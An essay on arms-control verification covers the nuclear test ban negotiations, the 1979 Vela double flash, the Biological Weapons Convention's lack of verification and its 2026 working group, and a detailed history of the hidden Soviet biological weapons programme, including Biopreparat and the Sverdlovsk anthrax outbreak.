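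A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. Governments tolerate this because the inspections reveal little about the rest of their armed forces. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and in 1979 Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned weapons. Neither government would have let the other examine its satellites closely enough to tell whether they were weapons. AI software poses the same problem, because its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and inspecting it could reveal military secrets. This is one reason people who want to monitor AI often propose monitoring computing power instead.

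A technology's place in the table can change. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and similar launch pads. By 1970 the missiles were in silos and the space rockets were not, so they were much easier to tell apart.

Nuclear explosions posed no such problem, since the PTBT banned peaceful ones too. The difficulty lay in telling an explosion underground from an earthquake.

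### The Conference of Experts

In July 1958 scientists from eight countries, four from each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva to work out how to check compliance with a complete test ban. After seven weeks they agreed on a plan for 160 to 170 control posts on land, about ten ships, and flights to collect air samples. Each post would have around 30 specialists, with instruments to detect sound waves, radio pulses, radioactive debris and tremors in the ground.

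The network would have had a good chance of detecting a one-kiloton explosion in the lower atmosphere, less than a tenth the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Underground explosions were harder to detect. Rock muffles the flash and sound and normally traps the debris, so a distant observer can normally detect only the tremor, which could be mistaken for one of the thousands of small earthquakes that happen every year.

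The experts planned to tell explosions from earthquakes by the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes the rock outwards on all sides, so every station should record a push. In an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations record a push and others a pull. A clear pull at any station therefore rules out an explosion. But if the tremor is weak, background noise hides the first movement and nobody can tell which it was. The experts estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year, each as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, would remain in doubt, and inspectors would have to visit those places.

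The experts had based their underground estimates largely on a single American explosion, the Rainier test of 1957. In October 1958 the United States carried out several more underground tests, and the signals were weaker and harder to read than the experts had expected. When American diplomats presented the new data in January 1959, the Soviet delegation suspected them of reopening a question the scientists had settled.

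Albert Latter, Teller's co-author, then calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity could make its tremor about 300 times weaker. In a 1966 experiment in a Mississippi salt cavity, the tremor was about 70 times weaker. A country that wanted to cheat would first have to dig an enormous cavity secretly, but opponents of a complete ban could now argue that tests might be hidden this way, and no affordable number of control posts could rule that out.

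### The moratorium

The day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year once treaty talks began on 31 October 1958. All three testing powers hurried through a last round of tests. The Soviet Union carried out two more in the first days of November before it stopped too. For almost three years, none of the three set off a nuclear bomb, although there was no signed agreement or inspection.

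The nuclear powers that had stopped testing did not quite agree on what counted as a test. Los Alamos scientists carried out a few dozen experiments in which the nuclear reaction released no more energy than a small quantity of ordinary explosive. The US government decided that these were not tests, and no foreign instrument could have detected them.

Eisenhower declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume nuclear testing, though he promised to give notice first. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume its own tests. It carried out the first two days later and more than fifty in about two months.

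American instruments detected the new Soviet tests at once. But the United States had missed the preparations, which must have taken months, and it was not ready to respond with a comparable series until the following spring. Kennedy said in March 1962 that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. The inspections then under discussion would not have helped, because they were meant to find explosions and the Soviet Union set none off while it prepared. Its advantage came from being ready to test, which no one had proposed to ban.

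### How many inspections?

Meanwhile, the three powers were negotiating over visits to the sites of suspicious tremors. In 1959 Macmillan suggested to Khrushchev a fixed number of visits a year, so that each side would know the most it would have to accept. The United States wanted about twenty a year on Soviet territory, and in 1960 the Soviet Union offered three.

In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting two or three on-site inspections a year, because he believed the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that this would be enough. Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten. Khrushchev had used the supposed offer to persuade his colleagues to accept inspections, and he felt cheated. The Americans came down to seven, but the two sides got no closer. They never settled how large an area a team could search or who would choose its members.

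Suppose that 70 tremors a year on Soviet territory remained unexplained, that five of them were secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test when they reached one.

| Inspections a year | Chance of finding at least one test |
|---|---|
| 3 | 20% |
| 7 | 42% |
| 20 | 82% |

Real inspectors would have done better by choosing places where satellites had photographed new roads or drilling rigs. But they might have done worse because a buried explosion leaves little evidence on the surface, and they might have had to drill in exactly the right spot.

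In Coe and Vaynman's model, how likely a state must be to detect cheating depends on how much the cheat stands to gain. A few small secret tests would not have changed the military balance much, so even seven inspections might have been enough. Many senators disagreed, partly because they suspected that the Soviet Union would gain more from such tests than American officials claimed.

Each visit would have let a foreign team search hundreds of square kilometres of Soviet countryside. Khrushchev's fear that inspectors would discover Soviet weakness was a clear example of the trade-off. But that secret had already lost much of its value, because by late 1961 American satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the West had feared.

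### Watching the atmosphere from outside

Explosions in the open are much harder to hide. On 3 September 1949, five days after the first Soviet test, an American weather aircraft flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive dust from it. Chemists can tell from such dust roughly when a bomb went off and something about how it worked. Sound from an underwater explosion travels thousands of kilometres through the ocean. In 1963 detection was less certain in space than in the air or under water, and the United States launched its first Vela satellites, built to detect nuclear explosions in space, a week after the PTBT entered into force.

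The PTBT therefore covers the environments that states could monitor with national technical means, their own instruments for watching others from outside. It leaves out underground testing, which would have required on-site visits to verify. Coe and Vaynman do not discuss the treaty, but their model predicts this outcome well. The atmospheric tests that France and China carried out after 1963 were also publicly known.

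### The flash of September 1979

On 22 September 1979 a Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean south of Africa. A nuclear explosion in the air produces a double flash because its shock wave briefly becomes opaque and hides the fireball, which shines through again a fraction of a second later. Vela satellites had recorded 41 earlier double flashes, all from nuclear tests.

The evidence about this flash was less clear. Two sensors on the satellite disagreed about how bright the light was, and American aircraft searching for debris found none. A White House panel of scientists, chaired by Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded in 1980 that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion. The panel suggested that a tiny meteoroid had struck the satellite and knocked off fragments that reflected sunlight.

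Many American intelligence and weapons scientists thought the panel was wrong. The Naval Research Laboratory found underwater sounds consistent with an explosion in the area, and a researcher reported traces of iodine-131 in the thyroids of Australian sheep. In a diary entry from February 1980, published thirty years later, Carter wrote that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had carried out a test at sea near South Africa. Israel has never confirmed carrying out the test.

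Israel and South Africa had both joined the PTBT, so a test by either would have been a violation. But the treaty has no body that could have investigated, and no party demanded an inquiry. The scientific doubts were real, but they were also convenient for Carter, because an official finding against Israel would have been awkward. He had just brokered Israel's peace treaty with Egypt and was campaigning against the spread of nuclear weapons.

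The flash is the hardest case for the claim that the PTBT can be checked from outside. An instrument detected something the same day, but almost half a century later no government has been held to account. This is more likely when one government holds the evidence in secret, because it can decide alone what to say. The organisation preparing for the CTBT now collects data from about 300 monitoring stations and shares them with all its member states, so a similar event today would be harder to play down.

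### Why the BWC had no verification

The American officials who wanted the BWC thought biological weapons were worth little, so in terms of the model they needed hardly any monitoring. They misjudged how much the Soviet Union stood to gain from cheating. The model leaves out this kind of mistake because its states know each other's gains.

The main remedy under the Biological Weapons Convention is a complaint to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation, including one of itself. Governments have used this procedure only once, in 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories and asked for an inquiry. Only China voted with Russia. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

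Even inspectors with full access would have trouble judging whether a laboratory's germs are legal, because that depends on their purpose and quantity, and inspectors cannot see intentions. As CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out, this rule, the "general purpose criterion", has the advantage of never going out of date, since it covers germs that nobody has discovered yet.

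Measuring quantities of material helps inspectors less with biological weapons than with nuclear ones. An inspector at a uranium plant can compare what went in with what came out and look for a shortfall. Bacteria multiply, so a state that keeps a few legal vials can grow a large stock within weeks and has no need to store one. It could grow them in the fermenters used to make vaccines or food additives, and the staff could sterilise the equipment before a visit. Defensive research also needs dangerous germs, and sometimes chambers for testing how they spread through the air, so finding either would not by itself prove a violation.

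Around 2000, an American military agency bought equipment on the open market and built a small germ plant in Nevada to see whether anyone would notice. The plant used harmless bacteria and apparently attracted no suspicion.

### Trial inspections and the protocol

After the Gulf War raised fears of Iraqi germ weapons, the parties to the BWC asked a group of government experts, VEREX, whether verification was feasible. In 1992 and 1993 the group assessed 21 measures, including satellite pictures, trade records, interviews, sampling and permanently installed instruments. It concluded that no single measure would be enough to determine whether a state was complying, but that some combinations would help.

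Several governments then held trial inspections in their own countries. Britain, Australia and Brazil ran exercises at industrial or research sites, and Canada and the Netherlands jointly inspected a large vaccine plant. The inspectors generally learned most from talking to staff, walking round the site and comparing the equipment with the records. Companies worried most about sampling, because a sample taken off site could contain a valuable strain.

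These exercises showed that a careful host could protect most of its commercial secrets. They were much weaker evidence that inspectors would catch a cheat, because the hosts were mostly cooperative and had no violations to hide.

Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995. By spring 2001 their chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. Under it, states would have declared their defence programmes and their most relevant laboratories and factories. A new organisation would have visited a limited number of these sites, chosen at random and given advance notice, and any party could have requested an investigation of a suspected violation.

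On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol and said no redrafting could save it. His government argued that the protocol would not catch determined cheats, and that it would expose drug companies' secrets and American defences against germ weapons. It also feared the protocol would weaken export controls. Britain and the rest of the European Union had been willing to accept the text despite its faults. In December the United States tried to end the negotiators' mandate, and the review conference broke up in disorder.

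The American position was less contradictory than critics claimed. Visits can be too weak to expose a hidden programme and still intrusive enough to reveal a vaccine under development. This is the transparency-security trade-off at its worst, because the most access a state can safely allow is less than inspectors need to detect a violation. But American negotiators had themselves weakened the text by working to restrict visits. And in September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed secret American defence projects, including the Nevada plant and a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. The government said these were legal. Other states might well have asked for an explanation, and the protocol would have given them a place to do so.

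### The Working Group as of December 2026

In 2022, after governments had avoided the subject for two decades, a review conference set up a working group on strengthening the BWC. The group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) covers seven topics, including compliance and verification, confidence-building, scientific developments and help for states that suffer an attack.

The group will not produce a verification system itself. According to CBW Events, its members agreed in February 2026 that the next review conference, in 2027, should create another group to discuss compliance and verification. Even the terms for that discussion have been hard to write. The draft includes the phrase "possible legally-binding measures", and some delegations object to the word "possible" because they think effective verification cannot be voluntary. The United States wanted to confine the talks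 to the ban itself and the duty to destroy stocks (Articles I and II). Many others wanted a wider scope, and some want to include the promise of cooperation in peaceful biology.

In August American delegates questioned the phrase "legally-binding", while India wanted any arrangement to treat all states equally. A Dutch diplomat proposed a compromise on scope, using language from Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention. According to a United Nations transcript, the proposal covers prohibited activities, agents and toxins with their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. By the end of the session delegates had accepted most of the wording on verification.

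CBW Events reported the secretariat's calculation that delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft. But no part is final until they accept the whole text by consensus. They have yet to settle how far the new bodies must work by consensus and what powers the annual meeting of parties should have. The hardest question concerns export restrictions and sanctions, which some importing countries want to be able to challenge. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, although delegates have also had trouble with American positions.

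The group's tenth and last session is due in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session*. If it succeeds, the review conference can start the verification group in 2027. The chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, has urged members to find ways of putting the decisions into effect that year rather than waiting for the following review conference, due in 2032.

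### Help or false comfort

Inspections could deter cheating without always catching it. In the model, an 11% chance of detection was enough when the weapon was worth 50. Inspections also force a cheating state to keep its cover story consistent with its records, its purchases and what its staff say. They give an honest state a way to answer accusations, which Ukraine could have used in 2022 to respond to claims about its laboratories.

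The best real evidence comes from Iraq, where UN inspectors found that the country had imported tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraqi officials could not explain where the nutrients had gone, and on 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced germs for weapons. Saddam's son-in-law defected in August, which led Iraq to concede that it had also filled bombs and missile warheads. Coe and Vaynman credit his defection with the discovery of most of the programme, but it came some weeks after the first admission.

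Opponents can point to the same case. The inspectors had powers that no state would grant voluntarily, and they still needed four years. During that time they visited Al Hakam, Iraq's main anthrax factory, which Iraq said was an animal feed plant. They did not destroy it until 1996.

Iraq is also the clearest example of inspections giving false assurance. Before 1991, international inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found nothing wrong, while Iraqi scientists in other buildings on the same site were working on enriching uranium for a bomb.

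Passing an inspection gives little reassurance if inspections rarely catch cheats. Suppose that 2 states in 100 have secret biological weapons programmes, and that a round of inspections exposes a programme 20% of the time. A state that passes still has a 1.6% chance of being a cheat, down from 2%. Suppose inspectors also find something suspicious in 5% of honest states. They would then accuse about twelve honest states for every guilty one. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their model, but note that frequent ones would make an agreement harder to sustain, because a state that complied might be punished anyway.

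Governments that treat a passed inspection as proof of compliance might cut spending on intelligence and vaccines, or disbelieve a defector because his country's laboratories had passed. A government that understood the numbers would do neither, but a minister who has to defend the cost of inspections in public will be tempted to say they show the country is safe.

Inspections would work better against a large state programme than a small one. If each secret site has a 20% chance of being exposed, independently of the others, a programme with one site has an 80% chance of escaping detection, while a programme with twenty has only about a 1% chance of keeping them all secret. This estimate overstates the inspectors' chances, because a government chooses which sites to declare and can coach the staff at all of them. When Russia, Britain and the United States arranged visits to one another's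 laboratories in the early 1990s, the visits broke down in mutual suspicion.

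## How the Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union helped write the final text of the BWC, signed it in April 1972 and became one of its three depositary governments. A few months earlier, Soviet leaders had secretly agreed to expand the country's biological weapons programme. It ran until at least 1992 and became the largest any country has had.

Most of what outsiders know about the programme comes from *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a 2012 history by Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland, and Raymond Zilinskas, a microbiologist. They interviewed scientists who had worked in the programme and obtained some Communist Party papers from its last years. Russia keeps the military archives closed, and the officers who ran the programme have spoken about it only to deny it. Historians therefore know a good deal about who worked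 where but much less about why the leaders wanted the weapons.

### An expansion approved before the signing

The Soviet army began work on biological weapons in 1928. Zilinskas (2016) reports in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that by the late 1960s some officials in the Ministry of Defence thought the work was getting nowhere and that a strong nuclear power did not need it. Nixon's advisers were coming to much the same view of American biological weapons. In 1969 the CIA believed that the Soviet military was sceptical too. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, calls the CIA "far off the mark". That is fair for the following two decades, but in 1969 there were sceptics in the ministry, and they might have won the argument.

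According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Central Committee of the Communist Party under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of the biological weapons programme at the end of 1971. Smithson adds that the government set up a secret council in 1972 to supervise the work, and in 1973 created Biopreparat, the organisation that hid much of it, by decree, although Zilinskas dates the order to create Biopreparat to 1971. A 1974 edict launched a civilian biotechnology programme, which made new biological institutes look unremarkable.

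When the Soviet Union ratified the BWC in February 1975, it claimed that it had no biological weapons and therefore nothing to declare, according to a University of Maryland (2013) presentation. The treaty entered into force that March, and from then on the Soviet programme was illegal.

### Biopreparat

Officially, Biopreparat was a civilian enterprise, and many of its institutes and factories did make medicines for people and animals, some of them for export. But it answered to the 15th Directorate of the Soviet General Staff, which paid for and supervised its weapons work and supplied most of its staff. Soviet officials called such a cover story a "legend". Zilinskas thinks this one was easy to believe because the country already had a large industry that used microbes to make drugs and food supplements.

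The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran the rest of the programme. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 sites in all, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight were factories that stood ready to start production if a major war with the United States seemed likely. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a higher count, with five military sites and nearly 50 under civilian cover. Smithson, like Leitenberg, gives a total of 40 to 50, but her figures for each ministry add up to about 75. The difference probably comes from counting institutes that did only a little work for the programme.

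Smithson puts the programme's staff at about 65,000, including roughly 30,000 in Biopreparat, 15,000 under the 15th Directorate and 10,000 in the Ministry of Agriculture. She relies heavily on Ken Alibek, a military doctor who was Biopreparat's deputy director and published a memoir in 1999. Few witnesses were better placed, but others dispute some of what he wrote. The CIA and the Pentagon concluded that he had exaggerated how much the factories made, although Western visitors later found their capacity astonishing. Alibek also described long-range missiles armed with germs, but in a passage quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas insist that no such weapon was ever completed.

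According to Smithson, the programme had four levels of secrecy. New recruits thought they had joined ordinary research institutes, though they noticed guards around nearby buildings and rules against talking to colleagues in the next laboratory. At the second level, they were told that their work was for defence against an aggressive American programme. Officials told them that the Soviet programme was offensive only at the third level, and told them about particular weapons at the fourth. The pay was good and the best scientists could use special shops, but the KGB watched staff constantly and many felt they could not leave. The country had no free press to which they could expose the programme, and no law protected whistleblowers.

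### Did Soviet leaders think the Americans were cheating?

Every scientist Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings where the KGB claimed that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Some found the briefings crude, but others may have believed them. Christopher Davis writes in *Nuclear Blindness* (1999) that the Soviet Union did not believe the Americans would be foolish enough to give up the weapons, and regarded the treaty as a "worthless piece of paper".

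The United States had tried to look open. It let the press watch the destruction of its stocks. In August 1972 it took a Soviet delegation led by the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, through laboratories that it was turning over to cancer research. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial.

The Americans had also been lying, as the FBI and the US Army had fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research since 1965. After Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, they used a double agent to suggest that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out about the operation only in early 1971. It ended by the middle of that year, a few months before the Soviet leadership approved the expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme.

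The timing fits, but there is little evidence that the deception mattered. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reported that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their history, called the deception "a horrendous mistake" that may have led to the great expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from his interviews with former officials and senior scientists that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He also found no reference to it in the party papers, but those start in 1986, so they are unlikely to show what the leaders believed in 1971.

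Soviet intelligence never found a secret American weapons site, because none existed. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known that the American programme was over, but may not have told their subordinates. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to the General Staff, which helped the generals win money for their projects.

The Soviet position on inspections also counts against the idea that the Soviet Union sincerely suspected the United States of cheating. Britain's original draft provided for inspectors, who could have looked for the American weapons. Samore (2021), in *Bioweapons research is banned by an international treaty but nobody is checking*, writes that the Soviet Union supported the treaty only once these provisions were gone. If it had feared American cheating above all, it would have had a strong reason to keep them, but it had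 a stronger reason to drop them because it had its own programme to hide.

### Biologists who wanted money

By 1970, Soviet genetics had fallen far behind the West's. For decades the party had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics and helped the secret police silence his opponents. Meanwhile, Western biologists were learning to move genes between organisms. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a young biochemist who advised the Politburo and had impressed Brezhnev, wanted the Soviet Union to catch up, and he seems to have decided that the armed forces were the quickest source of money.

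Vladimir Pasechnik, the first senior scientist to defect from the programme, said that Ovchinnikov had written to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 calling for weapons based on the new biology. Pasechnik had not read the memorandum but had heard about it from friends in the Academy of Sciences. Ovchinnikov supposedly explained that the party would not pay for ten new medicines, adding, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas concedes that the remark may be apocryphal.

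An interview with the present head of Ovchinnikov's old institute, who had no wish to admit to a weapons programme, provides better evidence. He praised Ovchinnikov for persuading the country's leaders to take "biosecurity" seriously, listed three secret decrees from 1973, 1981 and 1985, and said that five institutes of the Academy of Sciences had carried out the work. Smithson also counts five Academy institutes in the weapons programme.

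Ovchinnikov needed a general's support and got it from Yefim Smirnov, a much-decorated army doctor who had run the older programme since the 1950s and had to defend it against the ministry's sceptics. Brezhnev disliked military questions and left them to the Ministry of Defence. The General Staff tended to copy any new American technology and thought the Soviet Union was behind in the nuclear competition. Soviet troops had also fought China on the border in 1969. The programme was also cheap. Yuri Kalinin, who directed Biopreparat, considered the weapons a surprise advantage at a small fraction of the cost of others.

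Nearly all the witnesses were civilian scientists without the clearance to know what the generals and the Politburo discussed, so they may exaggerate scientists' role. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Carus 2014), a review of the history, accepts that some biologists used military interest to raise funds, but points out that little is known about what the armed forces meant to do with the weapons. The scientists' campaign is still the best explanation of why a stagnant programme suddenly grew, since neither the Soviet Union's enemies nor its nuclear arsenal had changed much between the sceptics' complaints and the decision.

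### Few people knew, and few could find out

A weapons programme that breaks a treaty needs people willing to break it, and is easier to run if those who might object don't know about it. Zilinskas believes that the Soviet biological programme was more highly classified than even the nuclear one, because nuclear weapons were legal. Between 1990 and 1993, a team of American researchers interviewed former Soviet planners at length about their strategy for nuclear, chemical and conventional war, but the word "biological" does not appear in either volume of the results.

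But ignorance does not excuse the top leaders. The Central Committee had approved the expansion, and Politburo papers show that Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader in 1985, knew about the programme. According to Leitenberg, Soviet officers habitually lied to the Politburo, including Gorbachev, so he may not have known everything. Secrecy mainly kept diplomats and other officials who would have had to defend the treaty out of the decision, and left it to people who stood to gain from the weapons.

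It also kept the chance of being caught low, which Zilinskas lists among six reasons for the decision. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, Soviet leaders valued the weapon highly and thought detection very unlikely. They were right about detection. In *Nuclear Blindness*, Davis writes that the American renunciation and the treaty caused Western governments "to go to sleep". Leitenberg and Zilinskas found American intelligence on the programme in the 1970s meagre and often of doubtful value.

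Because its biological weapons were secret, the Soviet Union could not use them to deter anyone. It could have refused to sign the convention and kept the weapons openly, but other states might then have prepared defences or resumed programmes of their own. By signing, it gave up only the power to threaten its rivals, while they continued to hold back. This recklessness advantage was unusual because the treaty itself helped to create it.

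### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, began to die of anthrax. The city had a military biological laboratory known as Compound 19. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten or handled meat from infected animals, which does happen in that region. The authorities vaccinated residents, killed stray dogs and controlled the burials.

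By March 1980 the US Defense Intelligence Agency had accounts from four Soviet sources, which Smithson summarises. The most useful came from a doctor who had spoken to colleagues treating the patients. The patients' symptoms did not match anthrax from food or from a cut in the skin. Several military reservists who had been inside the compound had died of the form of anthrax that attacks the chest. About ten days after the accident, an epidemiologist had given doctors at the local hospitals the story that meat was the cause.

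In 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States and presented the meat explanation in detail. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had advised against American germ weapons in 1969, found it plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he took a team to the city in 1992 and 1993 to check. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but two local pathologists had hidden notes and tissue from 42 autopsies, which showed that the victims had breathed the bacteria in.

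In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, published in *Science* in 1994, Meselson and colleagues identified 77 patients, 66 of whom died. They used an official list of the dead, hospital lists, gravestones and interviews with relatives and survivors to map where the patients lived and worked. Most lived or worked in a narrow strip stretching about four kilometres from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cows died in villages farther along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind blew in that direction on Monday 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill.

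Tainted meat would have made people ill wherever they bought or ate it, and nobody has explained how it could have produced a straight line of cases from a military laboratory that matched one day's wind. The method required no access to the compound, but it did depend on a thirteen-year wait, the end of the Soviet Union and a risk two pathologists had taken.

The genetic evidence is less informative. In 1998 a team at Los Alamos examined tissue from eleven victims and reported a mixture of anthrax strains, which would be very unusual in a natural outbreak. In 2016 a team sequenced the bacteria from two victims and found an ordinary strain, closely related to one that Russia used for vaccines, with no sign of genetic engineering. The two results are hard to reconcile, but the later one suggests that the anthrax that escaped in 1979 came from the old programme and not from the new biology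 that Ovchinnikov had promised.

### Why suspicion brought no penalty

In March 1980, while the convention's first review conference was meeting in Geneva, the United States asked the Soviet Union to explain the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. The Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat, and the conference ended with no finding. The Soviet Union would have vetoed any action on a complaint to the Security Council.

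The United States had few ways left to punish the Soviet Union, which had invaded Afghanistan three months earlier. In response to the invasion, President Carter had already restricted grain sales, shelved a nuclear arms treaty and called for a boycott of the Moscow Olympics. The evidence was also secret and second-hand, and respected American scientists were prepared to defend an innocent explanation for it.

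The US government then damaged its own credibility. In 1981 it accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal toxins in South-East Asia, where refugees had described a yellow rain. Meselson and others showed that samples of the yellow material consisted largely of pollen from wild bee droppings. When President Reagan formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the BWC in 1984, the earlier accusation gave those inclined to doubt him a reason. He kept negotiating with Moscow about nuclear missiles, which mattered far more to him.

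When underground nuclear tests leaked radioactive material, both superpowers knew and chose to keep quiet. After the Sverdlovsk accident, however, American officials suspected a violation but did not grasp its scale, because an accident at one laboratory did not reveal that there were dozens of others.

### Defectors and denials

Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Leitenberg dates this to late October and Zilinskas to March. He told British and American officials what Biopreparat was for, and in March 1990 the two governments jointly asked the Soviet Union to end the programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991, President Bush, Margaret Thatcher and their ministers and ambassadors raised the matter as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed.

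Britain and the United States raised the programme with Gorbachev in private. In those months he was allowing Germany to reunify and facing opponents at home who soon tried to overthrow him, so the two governments had good reason not to humiliate him. He may have lacked the power to close the programme even if he had wanted to. The Politburo had discussed what it called "special problems" since November 1986, and the proposal was to destroy the stocks and keep everything else. Alibek claims that Gorbachev signed a five-year plan in 1987 worth about a billion dollars for new agents and factories. Both accounts can be true, since the factories could have replaced the stocks.

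American and British experts visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991 and came away more suspicious. In December a Soviet team that included Alibek toured former American weapons sites. He later wrote that he had believed in a secret American programme until he saw the abandoned buildings. If so, the KGB's story had convinced even Biopreparat's second-in-command, which is the best evidence that people well above the ordinary laboratory staff sincerely believed it. Alibek left for the United States in 1992.

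Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, had been the party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak. In 1992, under American pressure, he admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme, which had continued until that March. He also said the military had caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk. He promised to end the programme and dismiss the officers who had run it, but they stayed in their posts.

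### The visits that stopped

More defectors then reported that work was still going on. In September 1992 Britain and the United States got Russia to sign the Trilateral Statement, in which it agreed to let them visit its biological sites, first the non-military ones and then those of the Ministry of Defence. In return, Russia could visit theirs.

Western teams visited several former Biopreparat sites in 1993 and 1994. Russian teams then visited sites in Britain and the United States, including plants of the drug company Pfizer, and claimed to have found signs of weapons work there. The Russians wanted equal treatment at every step, which let the generals answer each question about Soviet laboratories with one about an American factory. No Western team ever got into the military laboratories. Leitenberg blames the Russian negotiators, who "ran these negotiations into the ground" until the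 talks ended in 1996, and Yeltsin, who took no interest despite repeated appeals from President Clinton. But Clinton also needed Yeltsin's help with the nuclear weapons left over from the Soviet Union, and he never made cooperation on those weapons conditional on the visits.

Money achieved more with the former weapons institutes in Biopreparat and the Ministry of Agriculture. American and European programmes paid them to switch to civilian research and got access to the institutes in return. The military laboratories did not need the money enough to let outsiders in. Leitenberg believes that the institutes that took the money did become legitimate, and that almost nothing from the Soviet programme spread to other countries.

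### The danger to Soviet citizens

Most of the agents in the Soviet programme mainly threatened the enemy they would be used against. Zilinskas lists fifteen that it developed after 1972. Smallpox and pneumonic plague spread easily from person to person, and Marburg virus spreads through close contact with the sick. Four others infect livestock and can spread between herds. The remaining eight rarely or never pass between people.

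The contagious agents imposed a risk on the whole world, and Soviet citizens would have been among the first to suffer from an accident. The Soviet government had long known this. In 1937 a scientist at the army's biological institute infected himself with plague without realising it and travelled to Moscow. He infected two other people, and all three died. The authorities stopped the outbreak and moved the institute to an island in a lake.

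In July 1971 smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan. Ten people caught it and three died, and health workers vaccinated about 50,000 people. Smithson attributes the outbreak to an open-air test on the island range, as Zilinskas and a colleague had in 2002. The first patient had been on a research ship on the Aral Sea. Some smallpox specialists have doubted this explanation, and Soviet doctors at the time assumed she had caught the disease ashore. Five months after the outbreak, the Soviet leadership approved the great expansion of the weapons programme that may have caused it.

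Widespread vaccination limited the danger in 1971, but governments stopped vaccinating after the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, at the end of a campaign that the Soviet Union had proposed. Each year more Soviet children had no immunity, while the programme still kept the virus as a weapon. By the late 1980s an escape could have brought back a disease that had killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century.

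Some planners did think about contagion. Several scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that China was a likely target, and Zilinskas reasons that smallpox would have been a poor choice there because it could easily have spread to neighbouring countries. In Alibek's account of the plans, which Smithson repeats, smallpox and plague were likewise reserved for distant targets such as American cities. But distance would have given Soviet citizens little protection against smallpox, and none against an accident in a Soviet factory. The programme was reckless towards them because those who took the risk had seen what could happen, went ahead, and hid the accidents from the people affected, such as the residents of Sverdlovsk, who could not vote against the programme or even learn its name.

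### Iraq

Iraq's much smaller programme began in a similar way. In the early 1980s a university professor, Nassir al-Hindawi, proposed developing germ weapons to Saddam Hussein's office, which passed the idea to the country's main chemical weapons plant. Smithson describes scientists competing for favour and money by pitching projects to officials who may not have understood them. As in the Soviet Union, staff had good reason to be afraid of talking about their work.

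Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, when the ceasefire terms after the Gulf War required it to. Samore nonetheless counts its weapons as a violation. UN inspectors and a defector exposed them, and Iraq suffered years of sanctions, though it would have faced most of these for its other weapons. Other countries could punish Iraq because it had just lost a war and had no Security Council veto. Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022) point out in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime* that Iraq's case made the lack of checks in the BWC hard to ignore.

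Defectors are not a reliable way to find such a programme either. Tens of thousands of people in the Soviet Union kept the secret, and the first senior defection came fourteen years after the treaty entered into force.

### What Russia says now

After Vladimir Putin came to power at the end of 1999, Russia withdrew Yeltsin's admission. Its official position is that the Soviet Union carried out only defensive research. Leitenberg and Zilinskas report that Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the old programme.

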